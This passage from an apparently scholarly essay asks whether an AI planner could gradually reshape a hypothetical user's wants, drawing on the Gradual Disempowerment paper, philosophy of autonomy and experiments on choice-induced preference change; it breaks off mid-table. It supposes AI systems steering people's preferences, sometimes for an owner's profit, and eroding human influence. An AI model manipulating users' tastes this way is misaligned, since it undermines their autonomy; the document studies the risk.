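Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from one person to the economy, culture and the state. They describe a slow loss of human influence that doesn't require any AI system to seize power. They argue that these social systems currently give people roughly what they want for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and made more of the decisions, both sources of human influence would weaken together.

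They expect machines to compete with people in culture, making art and even providing companionship. Companies that gain from replacing people would use their wealth to build public support for doing so, which would in turn affect what people buy and how they vote. States might also gain "unprecedented influence over human culture and behavior". For Ruth, the planner would be only one supplier, since AI systems would also write the songs at the concert and provide some of the friends.

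To support the claim that the economy depends on people, Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP in the United States and that pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. They also argue that firms would hand over decisions to AI systems because these are cheap to copy, don't tire, and are subject to fewer rules than employees, so a company that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind.

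Other steps in the argument are closer to assumptions. AI would have to become a better substitute for people across nearly all thinking work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complicated ones. Governments would have to stop short of redistributing the proceeds on an unprecedented scale, and competition would have to remove whoever holds back. The economic figures are also not evidence about whether people's ends would change. For that to happen, something like adaptive preference or value capture would have to work through the new culture.

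Kulveit and colleagues answer two objections early in the paper. The first is that new technology has usually made people better off. Their reply is that it did so while economies and states needed people, so we can't learn from history what happens when they don't. That is a fair reply, but it also means that nobody has seen the loss of influence they predict. The second objection is that people would notice and act together to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a society trying to use the law to protect its economic position would find that companies were already using their money to change the law.

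This second answer is less convincing, because a government that still needs votes also has a reason to tax AI profits and pay them out. Kulveit and colleagues allow for something like this in a milder scenario, in which people live well on shares, redistribution or a basic income but have less and less say in the economy. Whether people end up poor or merely sidelined therefore depends a good deal on politics.

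A further difficulty is that they call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. Their main fear is that the economy and the state will drift away from those wants, but in Ruth's case her wants drift towards what the system supplies. By their definition, a planner that had taught her to love ticketed concerts and then supplied them would count as well aligned.

The incentives also differ. Galbraith's companies cultivate wants because they need customers. In the extreme version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI systems control most of the resources and hardly anyone depends on human customers, so teaching Ruth to want things would bring little profit. If suppliers do reshape people's ends, they have the most reason to do it earlier, while people still have money to spend and votes to cast.

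## The view that wants are always formed by choosing and only the manner matters

A hungry newborn cries without any aim. Once it learns that crying brings milk, it begins crying for milk. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) saw this as the start of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that what a child later wants depends on how its parents respond, and that if they answer every cry alike, the child's wants multiply without regard for anyone else.

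If wants begin like this, other people help form every want a person has. The planner's influence on Ruth's wants is then not in itself a reason to object, since her parents, friends and employers influenced them too. People who hold this third view ask how the influence worked and what Ruth herself did while her wants were forming. They disagree about which ways of forming wants are acceptable.

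### Learning to like novels

The economist Friedrich Hayek used this point against Galbraith in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agrees with Galbraith that production creates many of the wants it satisfies. He thinks the only innate wants are probably for food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing others enjoy things. But he denies that a learnt want is therefore unimportant. Hayek argues that Galbraith's reasoning, if sound, would prove literature worthless, since nobody wanted literature before anyone produced it. His own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him, and schools try to give children a taste for literature, even employing writers to do it.

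By the same reasoning, Ruth's love of concerts could matter a great deal whether she picked it up from her planner or from her grandmother.

The example of literature doesn't answer Galbraith's objection to producers who justify a product by pointing to a want they created. A teacher can defend poetry lessons by saying what reading poems has done for her pupils, beyond making them ask for more. The makers of Ruth's planner would need a similar reason, such as the friends she has made at concerts.

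Hayek also argues that no single producer can determine what consumers want. Every producer tries to make people want its goods, but its rivals do the same, and customers still choose among all the offers. He complains that Galbraith, by calling wants the "fruits of" production, suggests that producers determine them without saying so plainly. Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want.

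His reassurance therefore depends on many suppliers pushing in different directions. The push-and-decay rule gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. Suppose ten suppliers each change Ruth's liking for concerts by 0.001 points a month, and 1% of the shift fades each month. If all ten push towards concerts, the total push is 0.01 points a month and the shift levels off at 1 point. If each supplier picks a direction by tossing a coin and keeps to it, the pushes partly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.32 points (√10 × 0.001 ÷ 0.01). A single planner as strong as all ten together would shift her liking by the full 1 point.

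Hayek says that people who haven't yet formed firm habits learn what they want by looking at what their neighbours do and at displays of goods, then choosing what they like best. Ruth does something similar when she reads her three plans. However, on a shopping street she sees the goods of many producers at once, while her planner passes on three ideas out of everything available. Hayek thought that even if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, the example of other people would soon offset the harm. Ruth might take up singing because her friend Anna did. But Anna's example can offset the planner's influence only if Anna gets her ideas from somewhere else. If she uses the same planner, she has probably spent her evenings at concerts too.

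Hayek also thought Galbraith was trying to justify forcing people to spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of. An official who decided which plans Ruth could see would also shape her wants, and she would find it harder to escape the official than to change her planner.

### Finding out what one wants along the way

In Hayek's account, Ruth looks at what is available and picks what she likes best. Dewey thought that people often discover what they want only while working out how to get it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) and elsewhere, he called a person's goal an *end-in-view*. In an essay printed in 1964, he explains that this is an idea of the final result, which a person forms by considering which means would probably produce it. The person also uses the idea to direct action. A man's idea of the house he wants to build guides his work, but the idea would change if he learnt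 that the ground was too soft for a cellar.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Dewey in which a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She considers jumping it, then looks for a log to use as a bridge, but the only suitable one is narrow at one end. Her balance is bad, a fall could injure her seriously, and a hungry-looking bear is on the far side. She now prefers to stay where she is, having given up her goal because of what she learnt about the means. Dewey thought it irrational to fix an end before finding out what it would take to reach it and what would follow.

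One could reply that she wanted safety all along and only applied that want to the ditch. Dewey accepted that people can't deliberate without valuing something, though he thought they could question that value on another occasion. He also denied that deliberation only adds up fixed priorities. Suppose a man usually cares more about a suit's price and durability than its style, but needs this one for interviews that could lead to a much better-paid job. His usual priorities formed in different circumstances, so he has to decide afresh how much style matters, and he may care more about it afterwards. Stigler and Becker would say that he has always wanted the same things and has found a new way of getting them.

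If Dewey is right, a planner could change Ruth's goals by doing her planning well. Dewey thought that people reflect on what they are doing when something blocks a habit, and a good planner removes the blocks. When Ruth organises her own evenings, she rings Anna to fix a date, learns that Anna is caring for a sick father, and realises that she would rather help Anna than see more people, so her goal is different the next month. When the planner fixes the dates, she types in the same three goals every month and nothing interrupts her.

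At sixty-five, Ruth might write down the same three aims she had at thirty-five, which would be the reverse of what Galbraith feared. A believer in fixed ends would take that as confirmation, but to Dewey it might mean that she had stopped learning. Her aims would have changed much less than those of similar people who did their own planning.

That is an inference from Dewey's theory, and there are reasons to think the effect would be modest. Ruth still lives with the results of her choices, and Dewey thought that people test a judgement of value by acting on it and seeing whether they like the consequences. She gets 360 such tests, although she learns nothing from them about evenings that nobody proposed. A planner could also point out a ditch, for instance by telling her that the cheapest plan means missing Anna's birthday.

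Some philosophers object that Dewey confuses a goal with the plan for reaching it and overlooks that some means are not part of the end they serve. Looking up bus times teaches Ruth nothing about friendship, so she loses nothing by leaving that to a planner. Ringing Anna is different because talking to her is part of what Ruth wants. How much Ruth loses by using a planner therefore depends on which tasks she gives it.

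### Working towards a value one can't yet see

The woman at the ditch knows what a lake is and why she might like to see one. People also take up things whose value they can't yet fully see. A student might sign up for a course in classical music with only an inkling that it has something to offer. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, calls working towards a value one only partly grasps "aspiration". Aspirants take classes, copy people who already love the thing, and repeat exercises without quite knowing what getting it right would be like. Sometimes they pretend to enjoy it, even to themselves.

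Callard takes a puzzle about such changes from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, as when Ruth takes up swimming because she wants to keep fit, she has only worked out what her old values required. If it doesn't, she got it by luck or through someone else's influence. Either way, she hasn't given herself a new value.

Callard reverses the puzzle's assumption that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. When Ruth starts singing in a choir, her efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the singer she is trying to become, and she understands those standards better as she goes. The value is new to her, but she doesn't acquire it by accident, because she has been working towards it. This doesn't require the future to cause the past, since Ruth's present wishes and ideas still cause what she does.

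Ruth's gradual move towards concerts wouldn't count as aspiration, because she took whichever plan suited her and the liking grew by itself. Suppose instead that she hears a choir and wants to find out what the singers get from it. If her planner ranks plans by how much she is likely to enjoy them, it will put a year of singing badly far below another concert. She would have to tell it that she wants to learn to sing. It could then find her a choir, explain harmony and remind her to practise.

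Callard's account also implies that such help should shrink over time. A patient can leave the medicine to her doctor because she wants a cure and doesn't need to know how to produce one, but an aspirant can't have her teacher appreciate the music for her, because appreciating it is what she is trying to learn. As she learns, she relies on other people less. A planner that chose all of Ruth's practice pieces in the first year and few in the fifth would fit this pattern, but one that still chose them all after thirty years would not.

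*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants have no desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. If most people who join a choir already enjoy singing a little, a planner that follows Ruth's enjoyment may be a better guide than Callard's account suggests.

Another difficulty is that the later self's approval can't distinguish aspiration from drift. The Ruth who loves concerts also approves of how she came to love them. The work she put in might distinguish them, but people can also work hard at wants that someone else planted for profit. For example, someone might spend years mastering a game whose makers mainly want her to keep paying. Ruling out such cases requires a condition on the influence itself.

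### Would she object if she knew?

Callard discusses two other attempts to say when a change is a person's own. Jean Hampton held that people author themselves when they develop traits and interests that they want, rather than ones that others prefer them to want. Her example is an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown as a teenager and later left Wall Street for clown school. Hampton's test doesn't help much with Ruth, who now wants the concerts, even if the planner's owner is glad that she does. Robert Noggle contrasted changes that make sense given a person's core attitudes with changes that intrude from outside, such as "nefarious brain surgery". Ruth's thirty years of concerts don't fit easily into either group.

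The philosopher John Christman proposed a test that looks at a want's history. One reason for doing so is that two people could have identical wants and thoughts today, one after an ordinary life and the other after years of manipulation, and it seems that only the first is autonomous, meaning in charge of her own life. In Christman's version of the early 1990s, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold:

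1. She did not resist the way the desire developed when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Roughly, the test is whether Ruth would reject the want if she learned how it arose. It resembles Colburn's account of the fox, which couldn't keep its change of heart if it knew the cause. Suppose Ruth learns that her planner put ticketed outings first because its makers had trained it on text full of them. She may not mind. If she learns instead that the owner took a commission on every ticket, she may feel that someone cultivated her taste for profit, and the want would fail the test. She would have gone to the same concerts in both cases, and the push-and-decay rule would give the same shift,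 so the size of a change can't settle whether it was acceptable.

The result can also depend on how much of the history Ruth considers. She approved every step as her ideal number of concerts crept up from month to month, so she has no objection to any single month. If she had seen the whole path at thirty-five, she would have resisted it, but at sixty-five she looks back on it with the tastes it gave her. The three conditions don't determine which of these judgments counts. The budget in *Constructive Alignment*, a recent version of this third view for AI systems, applies to the whole path.

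A planner might also weaken Ruth's reflection without changing any particular want. If Dewey is right that people examine their aims when something gets in the way, thirty years with few obstacles could leave her out of practice, and her lack of objection would prove little. But it is hard to say when convenience starts to inhibit reflection, since a good secretary also removes obstacles.

Some wants fail the test even though they seem to be a person's own. Suppose Anna loves hill walking because her father made her walk up hills in the rain. She resisted at the time and still thinks he was wrong to make her, but she wouldn't give up walking now. By the first condition, she isn't autonomous in her love of walking.

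Vice (1999), in the master's thesis *Personal Autonomy*, makes the opposite complaint about a related account by Gerald Dworkin. Dworkin requires that people identify with their wants after critical reflection, and that no outside influence make this process alien to them. Vice argues that a person can meet both conditions and still clearly not be autonomous. Part of the difficulty is that tests like Christman's and Dworkin's are content-neutral, meaning that they depend on how a want arose, not on what it is for. Ruth could pass these tests even if she wanted only to do whatever her planner suggests. What she wants would also matter on the accounts that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls substantive.

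Christman later proposed that people need not identify with their wants, as long as they don't feel alienated from them. Quante (2013) criticises this change in *Autonomous by Default*. Ruth, for example, may never have given her taste for concerts much thought. She hasn't endorsed it, but it doesn't feel foreign to her, so it could meet Christman's weaker requirement but not the original one.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to a critic, Christman (1993) also acknowledged that his focus on desires had been too narrow. If the planner mainly changed the categories through which Ruth sees her life, there would be no single desire whose history she could examine, and she would probably use those same categories to judge whether the planner had served her well.

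## Does choosing something make people want it more?

When Ruth picks a concert over a walk, she might come to like concerts more for two reasons. Going to the concert adds to the habit stock in Becker and Murphy's model, and the act of picking it might raise her liking even if she never went. Psychologists have studied this second effect for about seventy years. If it exists, each of Ruth's 360 choices makes her like whatever she picked slightly more, so a planner that affects what she picks also affects what she comes to like.

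### Rate, choose, rate again

The psychologist Jack Brehm ran the first experiment of this kind in 1956. The design, which psychologists call the free-choice paradigm, has three steps:

1. Each person rates a set of items, such as household objects, by how much she likes them.
2. The experimenter finds two items that she rated about equally and asks her to choose one.
3. She rates all the items again.

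People typically rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The measure of this is the *spread*:

spread = change in the chosen item's rating − change in the rejected item's rating

Suppose Ruth rates two posters 5 out of 10 and chooses one. If she then rates her choice 6 and the other poster 4.5, the spread is 1 − (−0.5), or 1.5 points.

Dozens of experiments repeated the result over the next half-century. The spread was larger after a hard choice between two similar items than after an easy one. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance became the best-known explanation. In this theory, a hard choice makes a person uncomfortable because she has given up the good points of one item and accepted the faults of the other. She eases the discomfort by deciding the one she chose was better.

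### Two posters and a noisy rating

In 2010, Chen and Risen argued that this design can produce a spread even if nobody's liking changes, because people's ratings are imprecise. Suppose Ruth's true liking is 5.5 for poster A and 4.5 for poster B, but she first rates both a 5. The experimenter treats the posters as equal and asks her to choose. She takes A, which she liked more all along, and then rates both posters accurately.

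| Poster | True liking | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| B (rejected) | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

*Invented numbers.*

The gap has grown by 1 point with no change in preference. Her choice only revealed which poster was already ahead.

The size of this false spread depends on how well people's choices reflect what they like. If Ruth took B by mistake, the same ratings would give a spread of −1. If she takes A 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.6 points. If she tosses a coin, the average is zero.

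Chen and Risen tested the objection by having some people rate paintings twice and choose only afterwards. A choice can't affect ratings already given, yet the paintings people went on to choose had already risen in the second ratings. In the first study, the usual order produced no more spread than this control order. When Chen and Risen made the choice more important to people, the usual order produced somewhat more spread, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

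Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, showed the same thing with a computer simulation of ten people who rated 80 items, chose between pairs and rated the items again. Their likings never changed, but their ratings and choices contained random error. Over 10,000 repetitions, hard choices produced a clear spread and easy choices almost none. Psychologists had treated this pattern as a sign of dissonance, so comparing hard and easy choices can't separate a real change from the artifact.

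Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the design always produces a positive spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof contains an irreparable error. They built a model that meets all of Chen and Risen's assumptions but can produce a negative spread. This might happen if Ruth had first overstated the true gap by rating A at 6 and B at 4. After she chose A and rated both accurately, the gap would shrink from 2 points to 1.

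Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that the design is flawed and that the sizes of past effects are in doubt. They still think the long run of positive results counts as evidence, since the bias need not always point the same way. But they also prove that Chen and Risen's claim holds when the two options first get the same rating, which weakens this argument because many experiments deliberately used such pairs.

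### How much is left after the correction

Later experiments removed the artifact or subtracted it. In Lee and Daunizeau's *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, 65 people rated pictures of snacks, chose between pairs and rated the snacks again, while another 58 did both ratings before choosing. The average spread was 5.0 points in the first group and 2.6 in the second, so about half of the spread in the first group, which followed the traditional design, was artifact.

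Izuma and Murayama combined four early results that took account of the objection and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier review of studies that mostly hadn't accounted for it found 0.61. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs free of the artifact, and found an effect of 0.40 (interval 0.32 to 0.49). In a comparison of two groups, an effect of 0.40 means that a typical person who chose before rating again shows more spread than about 66% of the control group.

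An average across studies can mislead if researchers publish only the successful ones. Enisman and colleagues checked for this and found no evidence that it explained the effect, and they got similar results from several statistical methods. So choosing something does seem to change how much people like it, by about two-thirds as much as psychologists once thought.

The average is weak evidence of how long the change lasts, because nearly all experiments of this kind take the second ratings soon after the choice. It also comes from people choosing freely between similar items, whereas a planner that favors certain options might get Ruth to pick something she wouldn't otherwise have picked, and she might then come to like it.

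### Choosing without knowing what one chose

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, tested something close to this by having people choose blindly. They asked 21 adults to rate, on a six-point scale, how happy a holiday in each of 80 places would make them. They then told participants that the names of two places would flash on the screen too briefly to read, and asked them to press a button for the one they preferred. Only nonsense symbols actually appeared. After each press, the screen showed two places, with a star above the one on the side the person had picked. In most pairs, the person had rated both places equally.

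These choices carried no information about what people liked, so the false spread averages zero, as with the coin toss. People still gave higher ratings than before to the places they thought they had chosen, while their ratings of the rejected places didn't change. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, a computer picked the place and each person pressed a button to confirm which one it was. The ratings didn't change in those experiments.

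The effect was weak. Sharot says in Medical Xpress' *Current decisions shape your future preferences* (2010) that it is "much smaller" than the effect in ordinary choices. Izuma and Murayama note that it is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. The holidays in the study were also imaginary.

If the result holds, it matters whether Ruth makes the choice herself. When she chooses among three plans, the choice feels like hers even if their order or a default swayed it. If she asks for a single plan and follows it, as chat users in the study by Cheng and colleagues increasingly did, she is more like the people in the experiment whose computer chose for them. The choice might then have little effect on her tastes, although spending her evenings that way could still build a habit. The comparison is loose, because the computer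 in the experiment gave no reasons for its choices and a chatbot usually would.

### Three years later

Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, followed up with participants after two and a half to three years. In the first stage, 39 people rated the same kind of holiday destinations. About half chose between pairs of places they could see, and a computer chose for the rest. Only 18 people, nine from each group, completed the later stage.

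The nine who had made their own choices still rated the places they had picked in hard choices higher than they had at the start. There was no sign that the effect had shrunk, but a group of nine is too small to rule out substantial fading. The choices were also ordinary, not blind, so the artifact could have contributed.

Sharot and colleagues tried to measure the artifact by asking the control group to choose for themselves after all the ratings. Izuma and Murayama doubt that this works, because those choices came about three years after the first ratings and may contain a different amount of random error. They also note that Sharot and colleagues report a significant difference between the two groups in the immediate ratings but not in the later ones.

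One result looks like rating error. After easy choices, where people had initially rated one place higher than the other, ratings of the chosen places had fallen three years later and ratings of the rejected ones had risen. This would happen if the first ratings had overstated the gap, as in the example where Ruth rated the posters 6 and 4. Sharot and colleagues hadn't predicted this result and advise caution about it.

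Nobody in the study went on the holidays as a result of choosing them. Sharot and colleagues say the change they found lasts "at least until the decision is actualized". They cite a 1971 study by Vroom and Deci of business school graduates' attitudes to jobs. Experience of the job they chose reduced the extra value the graduates had given it, but they continued to think less of the jobs they had turned down.

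That difference could matter a lot for Ruth. She goes to the concerts she picks and finds out whether they are as good as she expected, but she doesn't find this out about the walks and suppers she turns down. After many months of rejecting them, she might underrate them. Her planner would have little basis for correcting her, since its only evidence would be that she never picks them.

### Believing one chose something else

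In another line of research, experimenters go further and convince people that they chose the opposite of what they did. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the person had rejected, and the person then explained why they had preferred it. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even counting people who said only afterwards that something had seemed odd. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

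The participants then chose again from all the pairs. They picked the face they had originally chosen 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, 56.6% after a swap, and 43.8% after a swap they hadn't noticed. In separate ratings at the end, the faces they had first rejected averaged 5.2 out of 10 if a swap had taken place and 4.6 if it hadn't.

Chen and Risen's objection can't explain this result. In their example, Ruth's choice shows that she already liked poster A more. Here people's real choices showed that they liked one face more, but their liking then moved towards the other. The swap did more than change people's belief about which face they had chosen, though, because they also held the rejected face, studied it and argued for it.

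Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, applied the method to political opinions, which we might expect people to hold more firmly than opinions about a stranger's face. They asked 140 people, mostly young adults on a Swedish university campus, to mark on a line from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with 12 proposals on health care, education and the environment. The software secretly moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint, and the experimenter then went over four answers with them, including those two. Half the participants only confirmed their answers, and the other half also gave reasons for them. Participants could correct any answer during this review.

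People corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest. They rated the proposals again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

The software chose at random which answers to alter, so the fairest measure of the effect compares all the altered answers, including those people corrected, with the unaltered ones.

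| | Shift towards the false answer, same day | Shift after about a week | Share of the shift that faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 12.8 points | 4.6 points | 64% |
| Second experiment | 12.1 points | 7.3 points | 40% |

*Points on a 100-point scale, relative to answers the software left alone. The last two columns are calculated from the estimates that Strandberg and colleagues report.*

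Both effects are large for a conversation of a few minutes, and both shrank quickly. One later measurement isn't enough to tell whether the rest would have disappeared in another week or lasted for years. In the push-and-decay model, the two cases lead to very different results after thirty years.

A week later, 41% of the altered answers that people had accepted were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer in the first experiment and 47% in the second, compared with 12% and 17% of unaltered answers. This comparison is less fair because people mostly accepted changes to opinions they were less sure of, which would have been easier to move anyway.

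Giving reasons made the change larger. Among accepted answers, people who explained the false opinion shifted roughly 10 points further than people who only confirmed it. How long they talked made no clear difference. A planner that asks Ruth what she liked about a plan, perhaps to improve next month's suggestions, might therefore make her like it more. A planner that keeps a record of her tastes could have the same effect as the altered survey. If it recorded that she loved live music after she had merely put up with a concert, and she accepted the note, she might begin to believe it.

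### Mixed results elsewhere

Results from other experiments are less consistent. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's survey answers during a Swedish election campaign. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and their voting intentions shifted. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues used the same approach in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants there were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* used false feedback to make people see themselves as more open to the competing candidates, but claims only that this worked "at least momentarily". Strandberg and colleagues cite a study of faces that found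 a change in preference on the day but none a week later.

Memory may also explain the results that lasted. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers asked people to recall their original answers to a questionnaire. When people had accepted an altered answer, 68% of their recollections had moved towards the alteration. They misremembered 19% of the answers that had not been altered. Someone who wrongly remembers favouring a policy last week may simply repeat what she thinks she said.

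If so, her new opinion depends on a false belief about herself, and learning the truth might undo it. Strandberg and colleagues took their last measurements before they told people what had happened, so the lasting shifts they report are in people who still believed the false answers were their own. Ruth might never learn that a planner had tilted her choices, so the chance that the truth would undo the change is less comforting in practice.

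### Why would choosing change liking?

Festinger's discomfort is one of three main explanations. Another, associated with the psychologist Daryl Bem, is that people learn what they like by watching what they do, much as they would learn what somebody else likes. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* develops this idea, noting that people have little direct access to what drives their behaviour, so they have to work it out afterwards. On this account, Ruth sees that she keeps picking concerts and concludes that she must like them.

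Lee and Daunizeau propose a third explanation. People often have only a vague idea of how much they like something, and a hard choice makes them think about it. Comparing a concert with a walk might remind Ruth that she enjoys talking on the way home, which she hadn't considered when she rated them separately. In that case, she works out what she thinks before she picks, so the picking doesn't create the want.

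The explanations lead to different expectations about what choosing could do to Ruth's ends.

| Explanation | A weak or vague taste | A strong, settled end |
|---|---|---|
| Easing discomfort | Smaller change, because she gave up nothing she was sure she valued | Larger change when she has to sacrifice one thing she values for another |
| Learning about oneself | Larger change, because her own choices are among her few clues | Little change, because she already knows what she wants |
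| Refining a vague value | Larger change, because there is more to work out | Little change, because there is little left to work out |

The prediction for the discomfort theory comes from Lee and Daunizeau, who argue against the theory. They acknowledge that they know of nobody who had stated the prediction before and that the theory's supporters could dispute it.

In Lee and Daunizeau's snack experiment, people also reported how sure they were of each rating and each choice. The spread was smaller when people had been surer of their first ratings, and larger when they were more confident in the choice. Lee and Daunizeau had predicted both results, and they argue that the discomfort theory predicts the opposite.

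Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, studied when people's ratings change. Of the 178 people they recruited, some rated both snacks in a pair at the moment of choosing. The ratings had already moved apart by then, so at least some of the change came before the choice was complete. The gap had partly closed when people rated the snacks shortly afterwards. Lee and Holyoak cite earlier work in which such a gap shrank over about ten days, or in as little as 15 minutes when people had other tasks to do.

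Thinking harder about the options can't be the whole explanation. In the blind-choice experiment, people had nothing to compare until after they had pressed the button. In the experiment with faces, any comparing they did had led them to prefer the other face. Learning about oneself accounts for both results. Discomfort might too, since someone who has just committed to one of two equally good places has a reason to find it better. More than one process is probably at work.

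### Settled ends

Two of the three explanations suggest that Ruth's wish to see her friends is less likely to change than her taste for concerts. Strandberg and colleagues' results partly support this. People were more likely to correct an altered answer when their original opinion was extreme and they were confident in it. People who did better on a short test of analytical thinking also made more corrections, but people who described themselves as more involved in politics did not.

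But confidence didn't reliably predict how far people's opinions moved afterwards. Strong opinions seem to have protected people mainly by helping them notice that something was wrong. If a planner tips Ruth's close choice between two plans, she has nothing like that to notice, because she really did pick the concert.

These experiments also tested preferences for holidays, snacks, faces and particular policies, which are closer to Ruth's tastes than to her ends. The explanations' predictions would differ more clearly if her ends were in conflict. Suppose one month she has to choose between a plan that saves £80 and one that includes Anna's birthday, and she is sure she values both saving and seeing Anna. If she saves the money, the discomfort theory predicts that she will afterwards care a little more about saving and a little less about seeing Anna. The other two accounts predict that she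 will care about each almost exactly as much as before and be sorry to have missed the birthday.

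## Do changes in taste last for decades or fade?

After Strandberg and colleagues altered people's survey answers, 40% to 64% of the resulting shift in opinion faded within about a week. But Sharot and colleagues followed nine people for about three years and found no sign that their shifts in preference had faded. It matters which result is more typical, because the more slowly a shift fades, the more the same small influence can change what Ruth wants over thirty years.

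Economists and psychologists have measured how effects on exercise, electricity use, shopping, food and politics fade over longer periods. None of this work involves AI systems. The estimates range from effects that lose about a third of their size in a month to effects that take decades to halve.

A change in behavior can last without a change in taste. If Ruth bought a season ticket on her planner's advice, she would keep going to concerts after the planner was gone because she had the ticket, whether or not she had come to like them more.

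### Liking rises with repetition, then falls

The psychologist Robert Zajonc drew attention to the mere-exposure effect in 1968, and more than 100 experiments have since found that people like things more after repeated exposure. If each concert Ruth saw on her screen made her like concerts a little more, the effect could be large after thirty years.

But the gains don't continue indefinitely. In a 2017 meta-analysis, psychologists combined 268 curves from 81 articles showing how liking changed with repeated exposure. Liking typically rose, levelled off and then fell. This pattern appeared with visual material but not with sounds. It appeared whether experimenters repeated one item on its own or mixed it with others, so offering a walk and a supper alongside the concert might not prevent the decline.

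Psychologists call the weakening of a response as something becomes familiar *habituation*. As an invented example, suppose that after *n* showings of the same concert series, Ruth's liking has risen by 0.10n − 0.002n² points. The gain peaks at 1.25 points at the 25th showing, falls to 0.8 by the 40th, and is gone by the 50th. At one showing a month, she would be back where she started after about four years.

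Decay reduces the liking built up in earlier months, while habituation shrinks what each new month adds and can eventually make it negative. So even if nothing faded, a planner that kept showing Ruth the same thing couldn't raise her liking without limit. Habituation also counts against Curmei and colleagues' mere-exposure rule, under which further showings never lower liking.

Some psychologists think that repetition works by making a thing stand out from its surroundings. If so, the number of concerts Ruth sees matters less than their share of her outings. If a planner put a concert in all three plans every month, no concert would stand out. They also argue that repetition makes feelings more intense, so if Ruth mildly disliked something at first, her dislike might grow stronger.

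These experiments measure liking directly, so they are good evidence that tastes change. They are less informative about a planner that shows Ruth a different concert every month, because most of them repeat an identical picture or word over a short period. A month between concerts might also give her time to recover from boredom.

### Habits that outlast a payment

Experiments on exercise test whether a temporary push can start a habit. In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) paid people to go to a gym a number of times during one month and then stopped paying. In both studies, attendance after the payments ended had risen markedly compared with the control groups. In the second study, their weight, waist size and pulse rate also improved, which suggests they were exercising more overall and hadn't just moved their exercise to the gym.

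The whole increase came from people who hadn't been regular gym-goers. This fits the tipping point in Becker and Murphy's habit-stock model, since a temporary push has little effect on a person already past it.

Later trials have been less encouraging, with effects that were usually modest and sometimes absent. Mariana Carrera of Case Western Reserve University and her colleagues studied people who had just joined a gym and expected to go regularly. They offered some of these new members a $30 or $60 gift card, or an item of their choice worth about $30, for reaching nine visits. The rewards did little to increase attendance and had no effect after they ended.

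The two results may be compatible. Charness and Gneezy's irregular attenders didn't yet know what a month at the gym was like, while Carrera's new members had already overcome whatever had kept them away. Similarly, a month of concert plans might start a habit for Ruth if she had hardly ever been to a concert, but do little if she already went now and then.

Gym records can't show whether people came to like exercise. They may have learnt how the machines work or stopped feeling out of place. Stigler and Becker would say that exercise became easier while people's tastes stayed the same.

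### When the energy letters stop

The American company Opower sends households letters that compare their energy use with that of 100 neighbours in similar homes and give tips for using less. In *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, Allcott and Rogers (2014) followed 234,000 households at three sites. Households were randomly assigned to get the letters or not, and after about two years some of the recipients were randomly assigned to stop getting them. The study could therefore compare households that still received letters with those that no longer did and those that never had.

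At first, households cut their electricity use within days of getting a letter, and then their use rose again. Among households that got letters quarterly, the immediate saving from an early letter faded at a rate that would have eliminated it in just over three months. After the first four letters, the immediate response was less than a fifth as large, but the savings faded more slowly between letters. By the second year, households that got letters were using about 3% less electricity than those that didn't.

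| Site | Saving in the second year of letters | Average saving after the letters stopped | Share that survived | Extra saving where letters continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Midwest | 0.85 | 0.59 | 69% | 0.34 |
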